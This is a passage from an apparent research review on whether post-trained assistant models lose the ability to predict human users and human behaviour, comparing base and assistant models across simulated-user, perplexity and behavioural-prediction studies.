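| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Rating as human-written by an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
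| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |

Naous and colleagues tested whether a model playing the user stays in role. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases. This looks like an assistant's habit, since a person who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, whereas an assistant has learned to supply one. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80.2% of the time, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's failures.

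However, this comparison provides little evidence about forecasts in the user's own turn. GPT-4o was instructed to play a user, so the results mainly show how far the Assistant's habits persist in role-play. UserLM-8b also had the advantage of extensive training for this task.

A second experiment is more relevant to the question. Naous and colleagues gave the same user training to base models and to their instruction-tuned versions, then measured perplexity on people's messages from a different dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 7.42 when training started from the base model and 27.25 when it started from the assistant. For the 1-billion-parameter model the figures were 10.33 and 18.45, so the larger assistant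 was a worse starting point than the smaller one.

Unfamiliar input can't easily explain this gap, because every model had by then trained on about a million examples of user turns in the same format. Other measures suggest that part of it is leakage. The 8-billion-parameter model that started as an assistant had learned whose turn it was writing but still sounded somewhat like an assistant. It was slightly better than the version that started as a base model at staying in the user's role (95.5% compared with 94.0%) and at keeping to the request, but the detector rated its messages as 56.5% likely to be human, compared with 80.2%.

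Before this training, however, the assistant models predicted the same messages better than the base models did. With no summary of what the user wanted, the 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 89.98, compared with 40.25 for its assistant version. For the smaller pair, the perplexities were 84.00 and 35.02. If assistant training simply destroyed the ability to predict users, the assistants should have done worse.

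The most likely reason is that only the assistants had learned the chat format. On the ChatGPT conversations, the larger base model had a much higher perplexity than the smaller one (98.29 compared with 37.68), which suggests that something other than knowledge of people limited the scores. A fairer test would show each base model the conversation in a format it has learned well, such as an interview, and score only the words of the messages.

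Naous and colleagues conclude that base models are neutral and that developers can train them towards either role. Their results support starting from a base model when training for either role. They don't show that the two roles need separate machinery, because no model in the study learned both at once. Training a single network on both speakers' turns, with role tokens to tell them apart, would test whether it can match the specialised models.

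### Predicting and acting

An earlier study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), suggested that some loss of predictive ability might be unavoidable. It compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies determine the reward. The post-trained versions had higher perplexity on web pages, scientific papers and news. They also did worse on chats with assistants, the text most similar to their own training.

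When Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each type of text, the post-trained versions still predicted it less well, which agrees with the later results on user training. The researchers add that the information might still be somewhere in the weights. Their experiment shows only that ordinary training doesn't easily recover it.

The same models predicted their own text unusually well. On its own text, a post-trained model gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. A hundred replies to the same prompt also tended to contain the same phrases in the same order, as if they followed one outline. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the replies.

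Li and colleagues argue that this predictability may be necessary for acting. To carry out a long plan, an agent has to know roughly what it will do later. In the card game from Douglas and colleagues, starting with a diamond is wise only if the player can count on choosing two more. Someone predicting other people's text instead has to preserve the real uncertainty about what they will write. Li and colleagues suggest that a single model can't fully do both.

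Their own measurements leave room for doubt that this trade-off has to occur. On text written by people, the post-trained models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so their predictions were narrow only when they continued their own text. The network could use a role token to determine when to be confident and when to be uncertain. The trade-off is unavoidable only if something prevents the network from keeping the two kinds of prediction separate, such as limited capacity or a lack of training on other people's words. The loss also isn't total, since when Marks and colleagues left out the chat format, Claude could still continue text much as a base model might.

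Two studies from 2026 replaced general text with records of human behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one task, people saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers measured the probability models gave to each person's actual response.

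Post-trained models from three families were nearly always worse at predicting people than their base models. The average gaps were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have been growing. Between Qwen2 and Qwen3.5, the gap for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 to 0.16, even though the base models were improving.

Post-trained models might do worse only because their forecasts are too confident. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. One that sharpens them to 95% and 5% has a loss of 1.23, although its top choice is still right 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's top choice was correct. Post-training reduced this accuracy too, so overconfidence can't be the only cause.

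Further training doesn't always make a model worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further to predict people in psychology experiments. On tasks that weren't in its training data, Centaur improved on its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The effect seems to depend on the goal of the training. Ordinary post-trained models had their largest losses in language and reasoning tasks, and the researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite what a base model has learned about human mistakes.

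Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, provide the clearest evidence against simple decay. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games and in repeated games with fixed payoffs. When the games lasted several rounds, the base models predicted people better by nearly 10 to 1. The post-trained models were better in one-shot textbook games, in choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other.

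Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training biases forecasts towards what a person ought to do according to standard theory. This helps when people's behaviour roughly matches the theory, as it often does in a simple game played once, but hurts once they start to return favours or take revenge. If post-training had made the model worse at predicting people in general, it should have hurt in both kinds of game. The pattern resembles leakage, since assistants learn to give correct answers, but the bias could also come from a network-wide change unrelated to the Assistant as a character.

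Varying the role labels could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could place the same human decisions in a user's turn, in an assistant's turn and in plain text with no template, then compare the model's forecasts. If the bias were equally strong in all three, post-training would have changed a predictor the network uses for every speaker. If it were strong in the assistant's turn and weak in the user's, the network would already be modelling the two speakers partly separately.
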